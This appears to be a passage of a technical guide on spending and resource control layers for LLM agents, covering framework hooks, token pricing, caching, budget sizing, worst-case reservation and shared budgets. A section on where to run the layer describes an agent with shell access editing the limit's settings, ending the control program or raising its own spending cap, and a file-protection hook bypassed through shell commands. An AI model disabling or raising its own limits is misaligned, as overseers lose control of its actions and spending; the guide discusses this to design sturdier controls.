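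Refused steps also go through the stopping test. Refusals cost money, so without this test an agent could spend its whole budget repeatedly requesting the same forbidden action.

If the layer calls a model to estimate a benefit, it should count that call toward the run's usage but not put it through the decision procedure, because the procedure would then call itself endlessly. Anthropic warns of a similar loop in its agent kit, where a hook that runs on each new prompt starts more agents, whose prompts trigger the same hook.

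### A worked run

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent whether a jacket bought in March can still be returned, and requests a refund. The budget is 20 cents, and only staff may issue refunds. A correct answer is worth $1, so a step that raises the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point is worth 1 cent. Each cost in the table includes the model call that reads the outcome, so a refusal costs 1 cent.

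| Step | The agent's request | Checks | Decision | Actual cost | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the returns policy | Allowed; estimated cost 4¢, with 20¢ left; adds about 30 points | Run it | 5¢ | 15¢ |
| 2 | Issue the refund | Forbidden | Refuse it | 1¢ | 14¢ |
| 3 | Have a large model compare the order with the policy | Allowed; estimated cost 15¢, with 14¢ left | Use a small model instead, at an estimated 3¢ for about 9 points | 3¢ | 11¢ |
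| 4 | Search customer forums for similar cases | Allowed; estimated cost 4¢, with 11¢ left; adds about 2 points | Refuse it | 1¢ | 10¢ |
| 5 | Answer and pass the refund request to staff | Allowed; estimated cost 2¢, with 10¢ left; the run is worth nothing without it | Run it and stop | 2¢ | 8¢ |

The search in step 1 cost a cent more than the estimate. If the layer had deducted the estimate instead of the actual cost, its record would have shown 15 cents left before step 3, and the large model's review would have passed the budget check. Actual spending would then have reached 21 cents before the agent wrote an answer.

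A plain spending cap would have allowed the forum search in step 4, because enough money was left. The layer blocked it because the expected gain was only 2 cents. This check makes the agent less flexible, because the estimate could be wrong and the forum might have mentioned an exception for faulty zips. A builder who doesn't trust the estimates can leave out the check and keep the other protections.

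The stopping test can also reject an agent's attempt to finish. The demonstration agent once answered a question about 15 countries immediately, without searching, and left every value blank. It had instructions to prefer a partial answer to none. Its builder added a check that rejects the agent's first final answer if no tool call has succeeded, so the agent has to look for evidence.

### How current frameworks expose the hook points

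Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them have limits on iterations and time, but none has a cost budget. Anthropic's kit, which wasn't among the eight, does have a spending cap. *Running agents* describes the hook points in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and *Types of Callbacks* describes those in Google's Agent Development Kit.

| | Around a model call | Around a tool call | At the end of a run | Built-in limits |
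|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Code before, after or wrapped around the call | Code wrapped around the call | Code after the agent finishes | Model calls and tool calls |
| Google | Code before, after and on an error | Code before, after and on an error | Code after the agent finishes | Iterations and tokens, according to Ye and Tan |
| OpenAI | A filter that edits the prompt before the call | Approval by a person | Checks on the final answer | Turns |
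| Anthropic | A spending check after each response | Code before and after | Code when the agent tries to stop | Turns and dollars |

LangChain lets developers wrap code, called middleware, around an agent's calls. Middleware can run a call once, several times or not at all, so a single piece can hold almost the whole decision procedure. For example, *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* counts model calls within one run or across a whole conversation. At the limit, it ends the run with a message by default, but it can raise an error instead.

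This counter runs before and after each model call. Retries happen between those two points, in the wrapped code, so a call that takes three attempts counts as one. With the default of two retries per call, an agent limited to ten calls can send up to 30 requests to the provider.

LangChain also discards some updates to an agent's state when outer middleware repeats a call that inner middleware has already recorded. This keeps duplicates out of the conversation, but it can erase the record of tokens that earlier attempts used. A spending counter should therefore be the last middleware in the list, closest to the model, and write directly to its own store. LangChain's advice to put critical middleware first is better suited to rule checks, which can then refuse a call before other code acts on it.

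When an agent reaches its tool-call limit, LangChain by default blocks further tool calls with an error message and lets the model continue. The agent can then write an answer from what it has found, but it can also keep making model calls, so builders should limit those too. They can instead set the middleware to end the run, but if calls to other tools are waiting, LangChain's guide says this raises an error, while its reference says those calls are skipped with an explanation. A builder who relies on this setting should test it on the installed version.

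Google's kit calls its hook functions callbacks. A builder can attach several to one point, and the kit runs them in order until one returns a result, then skips the rest. Google's example lists a policy check before a logging function. If the policy check blocks a model call, the logging function doesn't run, so the refusal is missing from the log. A builder can avoid this by listing the logging function first.

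Before a tool call, the kit treats an empty dictionary as no result, so a callback can't block the tool by returning one. If a callback returns an empty dictionary after a tool error, the kit counts it as a result, which hides the error.

These callbacks belong to individual agents, so an agent added later may have none. Google's plugins apply to every agent under the same runner, and they run before the agents' own callbacks, according to *Callbacks and Plugins*, a third-party guide to the kit. Google recommends plugins for security rules. They are also the better choice for a shared control layer, because teams don't have to remember to attach it to each agent.

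In OpenAI's kit, a run that exceeds its turn limit raises an error, but the developer can supply a function that returns a final answer instead, such as a request that the user narrow the question. When a tool needs a person's approval, OpenAI advises developers to pause the run and resume it from its saved state. Starting a new turn after each approval would make the turn counts inconsistent.

Anthropic's kit runs all matching hooks in parallel and applies the strictest decision, so one denial blocks a tool call even if every other hook allows it. The order of the hooks doesn't matter, unlike in Google's kit. But a hook that checks a rule may not receive the changes another hook makes to the same request. If one hook redirects a file to a new folder, a separate check may have approved only the original folder. A layer that has to work in both kits should therefore put its rule check, substitution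 and final decision in one hook.

The kit's limits on turns and spending also reset at different times. If a user's message is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, Anthropic's program starts a new turn for that message and counts turns from zero, while spending keeps adding up across messages. Hooks may not fire when a run reaches the turn limit, so a layer shouldn't rely on an end-of-run hook to record total spending. It can read the total from the kit's result message, although that figure may be zero after a crash.

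Council, mentioned earlier for its model-based controller, had an early form of the same division of work. A controller in its *ControllerBase* class received the context, the available chains of steps and a budget, and returned a plan. Because the budget was an argument, a developer could change it, or replace the controller, without rewriting the chains. The controller could also divide the budget among the chains and handle any that did not finish within their share.

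Council's *Budget* class recorded each expense with its amount, unit, kind and source. A later version had one function to check whether an expense would fit the budget and another to record it, which match the budget check and the debit in the procedure above. The controller in that version no longer took the budget as a separate argument, which made the code shorter but made it less obvious that every controller had to stay within a limit.

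### Where to run the layer

A builder can run the layer in the agent's own process, in a separate process, or at a gateway between the agents and the model providers.

| Place | What it can see | What it can stop | What the agent could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The full record of the run, including local actions | Any step that passes a hook | The layer's settings, counters and code, if the agent can run commands with the same permissions |
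| A separate process | Whatever the agent's process sends it | Any step that waits for its approval | The code that asks for approval, but not the layer itself if it has separate permissions |
| A gateway | Requests that pass through it | Those requests | Nothing in the gateway, but the agent could bypass it with a direct key to a provider |

A layer that runs inside the agent's process adds very little delay, but this is also where it is easiest to tamper with. If the agent has a shell with the same permissions as the layer, it could edit the settings file or end the program with one command. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to escape its limits. If a user asks it to find out why a job keeps stopping, it may conclude that the spending limit is the cause and raise the limit.

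Other code can also interfere with counters in shared state. In one LangChain sample, the program that starts a run passes in the starting number of model calls, so it can erase the record of earlier calls by passing zero each time.

Running the layer as a separate process under its own user account protects it from the agent's shell, but the developer must then decide what happens when the layer crashes or fails to answer. Anthropic's kit partly works this way, since it runs the agent loop in a bundled program and the hooks in the developer's application. If a hook that runs before a tool call exceeds its time limit, ten minutes by default, the kit blocks the call. But if the hook crashes, the call continues to the normal permission checks unless the developer has set the kit to block calls when a hook fails.

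Developers should choose the blocking setting for any action that could do serious harm, and accept that a bug in the layer will then stop the agents from working. If a layer only refuses wasteful searches, it should let the call through, because a few unnecessary searches do less harm than an outage.

A hook also misses actions that the agent takes with a tool the hook doesn't cover. In one of Anthropic's samples, a hook stops the file-editing tools from changing a file that often holds passwords and keys, but it doesn't run if the agent changes the file with a shell command. For that case, Anthropic directs developers to its sandbox, which restricts what shell commands can do. Moving the hook to another process wouldn't help, because the shell command still wouldn't trigger it.

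A control layer is hardest for an agent to alter when it runs in a gateway on another machine. A gateway also suits a budget that many agents share, because it can add up the cost of all their requests. If ten processes each enforced their own $5 limit instead, they could spend $50 in total.

Developers have less choice when a provider hosts the agent. OpenAI runs the loop in its Agents API, while the Agents SDK runs inside the developer's application. A developer who chooses the hosted service can still add checks to the functions the application runs, but depends on OpenAI's controls for steps that never reach the application.

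Most teams should run the decision procedure in the agent's process and cap total spending at a gateway. If the agent has a shell, a separate process should also hold the keys for payments and other dangerous actions, so the agent can't perform them even if it disables the local checks. An agent that can only search and write text hardly needs the separate process.

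## Setting the budget

Before a layer can enforce a budget, someone has to decide what it counts and how much of it a run may use.

### What to count

A limit on any one resource misses something that a limit on another would catch.

| Count | What it limits well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The bill | Delay, and anything without a price |
| Tokens | The amount of text the model reads and writes | Tool fees, and price differences between kinds of token |
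| Model calls | Loops | The size of each call |
| Tool calls | Load on search engines and other services | The size of what the tools return |
| Elapsed time | Long waits and tools that hang | Many calls running at once |

A cap on steps doesn't limit how much each step costs. According to Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. Fetching either one takes one step, and Anthropic charges no fee for the fetch, but the model has to read the result. With Claude Opus 5.5, that costs about 1 cent for the page and 50 cents for the paper.

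The gap is even wider with Claude Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper model, because its price per token is five times as high for any request with more than 100,000 input tokens. The paper has 50 times as many tokens as the page but costs 250 times as much. The higher price also applies to later requests for as long as the paper stays in the record. A builder can prevent this by limiting the size of each result as well as the number of steps, and Anthropic's fetch tool has a setting that limits result size.

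A token cap counts all tokens equally, even though an output token from Opus 5.5 costs 100 times as much as an input token read from the provider's cache.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited the number of tool calls in their tests of search agents. They argue that tool calls determine how much outside information an agent can find, and that setting an accurate token budget in advance is often impractical. A tool-call limit suits their experiment, where every call is a search or a page visit, but they still compared costs in money. Most production systems should make money the main limit and add looser caps on calls and time, to catch loops and hangs that cost too little to reach the money limit.

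### The price of a run

Providers charge different prices for new input, input they write to a cache, input they read back from it, and output. For a run with T model calls, the cost is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_{\text{in}}I_t + p_{\text{write}}W_t + p_{\text{read}}R_t + p_{\text{out}}O_t\right) + \sum_j f_j N_j$$

I, W, R and O are the numbers of uncached input, cache-write, cache-read and output tokens in each call, and each p is the price of the corresponding kind of token. N_j is the number of calls to tool j, and f_j is the tool's fee. The first sum follows *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and the second follows Liu and colleagues.

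A budget should count each input token only once, as uncached input, a cache read or a cache write. Bai and colleagues calculate uncached input as total input minus cache reads. If a provider's total includes cache writes, that method charges for them twice.

Anthropic's prices per million tokens, with a cache that lasts five minutes, are:

| Model | Uncached input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
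|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 input tokens | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Suppose a call to Opus 5.5 reads 20,000 tokens from the cache, writes 2,000 new ones to it and generates 500. The reads cost 0.4 cents, the writes 1 cent and the output 1 cent. If the model also runs a web search, Anthropic charges another cent, bringing the total to 3.4 cents. If Anthropic hosts the agent, it also charges 8 cents per hour of running time, but nothing for time spent waiting for a person's approval.

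### Why long runs cost more than proportionally

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the program resends the whole record, n turns send 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens. Doubling the number of turns therefore sends almost four times as many. With Opus 5.5, the input alone costs:

| Turns | Input tokens sent | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420,000 | $1.68 | $0.28 |
| 40 | 1,640,000 | $6.56 | $0.71 |

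With caching, doubling the turns multiplies the input cost by about 2.6 instead of 3.9. The cost of rereading the record still grows faster than the cost of adding to it, and becomes the larger of the two after 51 turns at these prices.

Whether rereading or output costs more depends on the prices and the length of the run. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 on five tasks from the same benchmark and found that output made up 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51.1 percent of the cost. Shortening the record would have saved relatively little in those runs, whereas taking fewer turns saves on both input and output.

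Material that enters the record early costs more than the same material added late. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calculates the extra input as the number of tokens added multiplied by the number of later calls. In a 40-turn run with Opus 5.5, writing the 125,000-token paper to the cache costs about 63 cents. Rereading it on every later turn adds 88 cents if the agent first reads it on turn 5, but only 13 cents if the agent first reads it on turn 35.

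In one of Ouyang and colleagues' runs, an agent answered a question about a long document in its first call, but couldn't save the answer because the file already existed. It needed five more calls to replace the file and check it, each resending about 130,000 tokens. The run used 787,465 tokens, about five sixths of them after the agent had its answer. Ordinary code could have saved the file without resending those tokens.

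The savings from caching depend on how the program builds its prompts. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested research agents with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions in *Don't Break the Cache*. Caching reduced costs by 41 to 80 percent, depending on the model. A provider can reuse only the part of a prompt that exactly matches the start of an earlier one, so changing one token near the beginning makes everything after it more expensive. A timestamp in the instructions, a different list of tools or a summary in place of old messages can all have this effect.

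A control layer can prevent prompt caching from working. If it writes the remaining budget at the top of every prompt, each call costs the full price for the whole record, so it should put changing information at the end. Removing a forbidden tool from the list during a run also changes the start of the prompt. The control layer can avoid this by leaving the tool on the list and refusing calls to it.

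Caches also expire. If a run with an 80,000-token record waits ten minutes for someone's approval, Anthropic's five-minute cache will be gone. Writing the record to the cache again costs 40 cents with Opus 5.5, compared with 1.6 cents to read it from the cache. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, which costs more to write.

### Sizing the budget from past runs

Builders usually can't predict how many turns a task will take, so they have to measure. Anthropic recommends running representative tasks without a budget, recording how much each one uses, setting the initial budget at the 99th percentile and then adjusting it. Asking the model for an estimate is a poor substitute, because models usually underestimate their own use.

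The measurements need to come from runs that a limit didn't cut short. Smékal first capped runs at 60 turns, and 112 of them reached the cap. With a cap of 120 turns, 108 of these finished successfully. The first cap had mostly stopped runs with sparse task descriptions, so it would also have understated the cost of those runs. An emergency cap well above the usual cost is still sensible during measurement. Smékal's was $4 per run, while the median cost of the five tasks ranged from $0.11 to $1.16.

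Estimating a high percentile takes many runs. The chance that at least one run exceeds the true 99th percentile is 18 percent with 20 runs and 95 percent with 300.

Smékal offers a cheaper way to estimate the cost of a new task. The study covered five tasks, with twelve descriptions of each, three levels of reasoning effort and 15 repeats of each combination. Smékal learned the relative cost of each combination from four of the tasks. A single 11-cent trial run of the fifth was then enough to predict its average cost under the other combinations, with a median error of 36 percent. Multiplying the predictions by 1.9 made them high enough to cover the true average cost in 90 percent of cases.

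Individual runs vary around these averages, so the limit needs a further margin. Repeats of the same combination typically differed by a factor of 1.34. If costs follow a log-normal distribution, which is skewed towards expensive runs, about one run in a hundred would cost more than twice the typical amount. A cautious first limit would therefore be about four times the predicted cost. This is a rough guide, because it comes from five tasks and one model, and Bai and colleagues found that runs on the same task could differ by a factor of up to 30.

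Builders should measure again after changing the model or its settings. Raising Kimi K3's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its average cost from 12 to 56 cents. In Bai and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks.

### Tight or generous

A tight budget lowers resource use per run, but it can raise resource use per finished run. Ouyang and colleagues used 288 recorded runs of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified to calculate what would have happened under different caps. The last column shows average use per run divided by the share of runs that finished.

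| Cap in tokens | Runs that finished | Average tokens per run | Tokens per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30.2% | 154,700 | 512,000 |
| 234,000 | 50.0% | 190,700 | 381,000 |
| 357,000 | 69.8% | 237,400 | 340,000 |
| 604,000 | 89.9% | 280,700 | 312,000 |

The highest cap is about 3.5 times the lowest, but average use rose by only 81 percent, because a run that finishes early doesn't use the extra allowance. Three times as many runs finished at the highest cap as at the lowest. A finished run may still have failed to fix the bug, so the table overstates the benefit of a higher cap if the longest runs are also the least successful.

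Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a search agent on very hard questions. Raising its cap from 10 to 100 calls per tool increased accuracy only from 10.3 to 12.6 percent, while the average cost per question rose from 5.2 to 9.9 cents. The cost per correct answer therefore rose from about 50 to 79 cents.

Bai and colleagues also found that higher spending had limited benefits. They ran each model four times on every problem and ranked the runs by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the models viewed and edited the same files more often. But Smékal's 108 successful reruns show that long runs sometimes succeed.

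A builder can choose a cap by comparing the extra cost of raising it with the value of the extra results. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, raising the cap from 357,000 to 604,000 tokens uses an average of 43,300 more tokens per run and lets another 20 percent of runs finish. Each extra finished run therefore takes about 215,000 tokens, which cost 22 cents at an average price of $1 per million. That is cheap if half of those runs fix a bug that would take an engineer an hour. A generous cap also increases the damage from a fault that affects every run, so it needs to be combined with a limit on total spending.

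### One figure or one per task type

A single budget works only if the tasks use similar numbers of tokens. With GPT-5.4, Ouyang and colleagues measured an average of 50,600 tokens for exam questions, 53,500 for questions that need searches, 475,600 for software problems and 771,200 for questions about long documents. A cap of 100,000 tokens would be well below the average for long documents. A cap of 1.5 million would suit them, but it would let an agent stuck on an exam question use about 30 times the average for those questions.

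The margin should also vary by type. The exam and search questions used almost the same amount on average, but the search questions were much less predictable. Ouyang and colleagues' forecasting program, which learns from past runs, predicted use before each run began. Its average error was 16 percent of average use for the exam questions and 64 percent for the search questions. Setting each limit at a high percentile of that type's own use gives the less predictable type a wider margin, whereas doubling every average would give both types almost the same margin.

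Builders should group tasks by measured token use rather than by how hard they look. In Bai and colleagues' study, 6.7 percent of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. Very narrow groups contain too few runs to measure, so a new type of task should start with a general limit and get its own once it has enough runs.

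### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic's server tracks what remains of a task budget, the soft limit described earlier, and shows the balance only to the model, not to the developer's program. A control layer therefore has to keep its own count.

The budget covers the model's reasoning, tool requests and answers, plus the tool results it reads. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of an agent that checks a code repository for security problems with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

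| Request | New tool results | Tokens the model generates | Counted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The program resends the record with the second and third requests, but the countdown includes each part only once, so the run uses 19,000 tokens of its budget.

This makes a task budget very different from a cap on billed tokens. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn would reach a 100,000-token budget after 50 turns, by which point the program would have sent 2.55 million input tokens. To choose a task budget, a builder should count only generated tokens and new tool results in past runs, because a percentile of all billed tokens would be far too high.

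The current documentation calls the three requests one turn, defined as everything the model does in response to one user message. An earlier version called them three turns. A new user message without tool results starts a fresh budget, even if it only tells the model to continue, but for now the countdown still includes earlier messages that remain in the record. To enforce one limit across a whole conversation, a layer must add up the use itself.

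When the developer's program replaces old messages with a summary, the server can no longer count the removed messages, so the developer can pass the remaining budget explicitly. If the removed messages used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget, the program sends a remainder of 83,000 with every later request. The program should not subtract the summary's tokens, because the server counts those itself. If Anthropic's server makes the summary, it also tracks the remaining budget.

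Lowering the remaining budget on every request while also resending the full record counts the same tokens twice. In the security example, passing 88,200 with the third request would make the model start from about 76,400, and the agent might finish too early. Changing the figure also prevents the provider from reusing the cached prompt.

The minimum task budget is 20,000 tokens, so the feature can't limit a short help-desk answer to a few thousand. Anthropic warns that if the budget is far too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, the model may decline the task, do much less than the user asked or stop with a partial result. A developer could mistake this for a safety refusal or a fault in the prompt, so Anthropic advises raising the budget before investigating other causes.

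The feature is still in beta. In June 2026, it supported Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since added support for newer models, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but not Sonnet 5. It isn't available in Claude Code or for agents that Anthropic hosts.

For a hard cap, Anthropic recommends combining a task budget with a maximum on the tokens the model can generate. That maximum applies to each request, so capping the whole run also requires a limit on its total spending. At the highest effort settings, for example, Anthropic recommends allowing at least 64,000 tokens per request. With that maximum, a 40-request run could generate 2.56 million tokens, which would cost about $51 with Opus 5.5.

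## Making the limit hold

A hard limit usually stops a run slightly after it has reached its budget, because the program can measure a call's usage only when the call ends. Code that compares past usage with the budget can block the next call, but it can't keep the current one from going over.

### A session cap in practice

In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) demonstrates an enforced spending cap for agents that Anthropic hosts. The agent had to write a brief on the market for software-monitoring tools and keep researching until it was confident the brief was complete. Avilla deliberately set the cap too low, at 10 cents. The agent ran ten searches in about 14 seconds, and the session stopped at 12 cents, before the agent had written anything.

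Anthropic's platform checks the cap between model requests, so the request that crosses the limit finishes before the session pauses. The agent's files, tools and conversation stayed intact during the pause. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued where it had stopped and finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83.

The overshoot depends on the cost of the last request, so it doesn't grow with the cap. A two-cent overshoot is 20 percent of a 10-cent cap but only 0.4 percent of a $5 cap. Late requests can cost much more than early ones, especially if the cache has expired, so a builder should leave a margin for the most expensive request the run could make. If several agents in the session work at once, each may have a request in progress when the total crosses the cap, and the margin should cover all of those requests.

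The cap counts the tokens used by the main agent and any agents it starts, at Anthropic's public prices. It doesn't count search fees. The agent in the demonstration ran more than 60 searches, which at the usual fee of 1 cent each would add over 60 cents to the $1.83.

A developer has to set the cap when creating the session, because Anthropic doesn't allow one to be added later. The developer can then raise it, lower it to any amount above what the session has already spent, or remove it permanently. When an unattended session reaches its cap, Anthropic can notify another program, which can then raise the cap or leave it unchanged, but a program that always raises the cap effectively removes the limit.

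### Reserving the worst case

A layer can prevent overshoot by setting aside the most a call could cost before sending it. Let I be the number of input tokens, M the maximum number of output tokens the layer allows, and p_in and p_out the highest prices that could apply to each. The worst-case cost of the call is

$$w = p_{\text{in}} I + p_{\text{out}} M$$

Let S be the amount already spent, R the amount reserved for calls in progress and B the budget. The layer sends the call only if

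$$S + R + w \le B$$

It then adds w to R. When the call ends, it subtracts w from R and adds the actual cost to S. Spending can't exceed B as long as no call costs more than its reservation.

In the previous section, a call to Opus 5.5 with 22,000 input tokens cost 2.4 cents because most of the input came from the cache. If the cache had expired, writing all the input to it again would cost 11 cents. If the layer allows up to 4,000 output tokens, they could cost another 8 cents. The layer therefore reserves 19 cents and releases 16.6 of them if the call costs 2.4 cents as expected.

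The drawback is that the layer refuses some calls that would have fit. With 15 cents left, it would refuse this one, although the call would probably cost less than 3 cents. Instead of refusing, the layer can lower the output maximum until the worst case fits:

$$M = \frac{B - S - R - p_{\text{in}} I}{p_{\text{out}}}$$

With 15 cents left and 11 reserved for input, 4 cents remain for output, which is enough for 2,000 tokens. The model may reach that limit before finishing its answer, so the layer needs to set a minimum output allowance and end the run, rather than call the model, when less than that remains.

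Reservation works poorly when the model needs room for a lot of reasoning. Anthropic recommends 64,000 output tokens for its highest effort settings, which would require reserving $1.28 per call for the output alone. A $1 budget would block every such call, even if most used only a few cents. For low-stakes runs, a builder could instead reserve the 99th percentile of past call costs and accept an occasional small overshoot.

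The guarantee also depends on calculating the worst case correctly. The layer has to count input tokens the way the provider does, and use the higher price if a long input triggers one. If the provider runs searches inside a request, their results add input that the layer never sent, so the layer has to limit those searches too. If a request times out, the layer should keep the reservation until it confirms whether the provider charged for the request.

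Ye and Tan say that, for these reasons, limits on money can be enforced only approximately, and they describe the output maximum as the way to bound them. They want providers to let programs reserve tokens in advance with a guaranteed limit and interrupt a response while keeping the part already written.

Runs overshoot time limits in the same way. Docker checks its limit between turns and does not interrupt a model call or tool that has already started. A tool that hangs can therefore run past the limit indefinitely unless it has its own timeout.

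### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts*, the paper with the $47,000 loop, is one of the few attempts to specify such limits formally and test them. A contract has seven parts:

| Part | What it specifies | Ye and Tan's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What the agent receives | A code repository and the number of a proposed change |
| Outputs | What it must return, and the minimum quality | A summary, a list of issues and a decision, with 80 percent of issues correctly identified |
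| Skills | What it may use | Web search, running code, legal knowledge |
| Resources | How much it may consume | Tokens, calls, searches, dollars |
| Time | When it starts and how long it may take | A 60-second limit |
| Success criteria | When the task counts as done | All items processed, accuracy above 95 percent |
| Termination conditions | What ends the run regardless | An exhausted budget, a cancellation, an unrecoverable error |

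A contract begins as a draft. Activating it reserves the resources and starts the monitoring, and it then ends in one of the four states described earlier: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. Each success criterion has a weight, and the contract is fulfilled when the weights of the satisfied criteria add up to a threshold:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\phi_i] \ge \theta$$

Here φ_i is a criterion, w_i its weight and θ the threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8, a contract is still fulfilled if only the third criterion fails. If that criterion is a manager's approval, the builder should make it a rule instead. Some criteria are impossible to check during a real run. An agent that reviews new code has no list of the true issues, so it can't check whether it has found 80 percent of them.

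Ye and Tan tested contracts in four experiments, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models.

One agent wrote a solution to a programming problem, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. They attempted each of 70 problems twice, once with a contract and once without.

| Average per problem | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of revision | 3.00 | 1.71 |
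| Model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90 percent, and its variance fell by a factor of about 525. Token use fell more on medium problems (92 percent) than on easy ones (76 percent).

The contract limited agents to 50,000 tokens, six model calls and three rounds, while agents without a contract had up to six rounds and no token limit. Agents with a contract were also told their budget and kept informed of what remained. Because the experiment changed all of these things at once, it can't show which change saved the tokens.

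The token limit almost certainly did not cause the saving. The reported variance is too small for any run under contract to have used even 30,000 tokens, so none came near the limit of 50,000. The limits on rounds and calls probably explain part of the saving, but calls only halved, while tokens per call fell from about 3,800 to 770. The budget messages may have made the agents write less. A few very long runs may also have raised the average for runs without a contract, where the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the mean. A follow-up could separate these effects by adding the messages, the round limit and the token limit one at a time.

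The agents solved 42 problems without a contract and 37 with one. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If contracts had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 13 percent of the time. The p-value corresponds to a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in success rate from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 2, so the data are still compatible with a serious drop in the success rate.

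If the loss is real, the contract saved about 436,000 tokens, or 44 cents at $1 per million tokens, for every solution it lost. That would be worthwhile for a batch of practice exercises, but not for bugs that an engineer would otherwise have to fix.

Three agents researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. They shared a budget of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. Over 50 topics, the shares the system assigned never added up to more than the total, but this only confirms that the code works, since it tests the sum before assigning the shares. However, one agent exceeded its share of 40,000 tokens by 40 percent, using 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

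Report quality varied much less with contracts (standard deviation 1.75) than without them (9.07). One very poor report written without a contract accounts for most of the difference. Excluding that report, the variance with contracts was lower by a factor of only 1.4, and Ye and Tan put the probability of a real reduction at 88.5 percent.

**Logic puzzles.** The third experiment compared three kinds of contract on 50 puzzles:

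| Contract | Reasoning | Time limit | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% |

The balanced contract solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than the urgent one and timed out 16 points less often. If every timeout counted as a failure, each agent gave a wrong answer to only 4 percent of the puzzles. The longer time limit could therefore explain the whole gain, though Ye and Tan interpret it as a trade-off in which more reasoning produces more correct answers. A builder who sees this pattern should try a longer limit before paying for more reasoning.

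**Crisis messages.** In the last experiment, agents wrote urgent public messages for 24 scenarios. Agents with a contract that set a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23 percent fewer tokens than agents without one (p = 0.005), with no significant difference in quality (p = 0.32). In a single case, the limit made an agent finish a task on which the agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted anything.

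Together, the experiments are good evidence that limits and budget messages make costs more predictable. They are weak evidence about the effect on quality, because the samples are small and each contract combines several changes.

### Several agents on one budget

When agents share a task, their combined spending has to stay within its budget. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. With c_j for what agent j consumes and B for the total budget, it requires

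$$\sum_j c_j \le B$$

One way to enforce the limit is to give each agent a share of it in advance. The shares can be equal, proportional to the expected difficulty of each agent's work, or based on what the agents request, up to a cap. Ye and Tan hold back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent, for coordination and unexpected needs. When an agent finishes, any unused part of its share goes back to the reserve for others to use.

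Suppose three agents share a $10 budget and the system holds $1 in reserve. If it divides the other $9 using weights of 3, 2 and 1, the agents receive $4.50, $3 and $1.50. If the first agent finishes after spending $2.50, its unspent $2 goes into the reserve, so $3 is available to the others. If the second agent then overspends its share by 40 cents, the reserve falls to $2.60.

Giving each agent a share of the tokens does not guarantee that the total stays within the limit, because an agent can exceed its share. In the research experiment, the overshoot was 16,000 tokens, more than the 15,000 that a 15 percent reserve on the 100,000-token total would have covered. The total held only if the other agents left enough tokens unused. A system that must never exceed its limit must also reserve tokens before each call.

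Docker instead lets several agents name the same budget and draw from it. A run therefore can't increase its allowance by starting more agents, just as it can't with a budget held at a gateway. Model calls that summarize old messages also count against the shared budget.

A shared budget avoids setting aside money for an agent that turns out not to need it. But one agent can spend the whole budget before the others start, which is a particular problem if the last one has to write the report. Docker lets developers give an agent its own budget as well as the shared one, although exhausting either stops the whole run. A new layer could instead refuse further calls only from the agent that has exhausted its own budget. With a shared budget of $10 and a $5 cap on each of three agents, no agent could spend everything, and total spending would still be limited to $10. The layer could also reserve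 $1 for the report writer.

Agents that run at the same time can also overspend a shared budget, even if each one checks the balance before making a call. Suppose five agents share a budget with 50 cents left. Each checks the balance, sees 50 cents and starts a call that costs 20 cents. Together the calls cost $1, so the run ends 50 cents over budget. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on whether one agent's spending is recorded before another checks the balance.

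The layer can prevent this by making the check and the reservation a single operation that no other agent can interrupt:

```text
reserve(worst_cost):
    lock the budget
    allowed = (spent + reserved + worst_cost <= budget)
    if allowed:
        reserved = reserved + worst_cost
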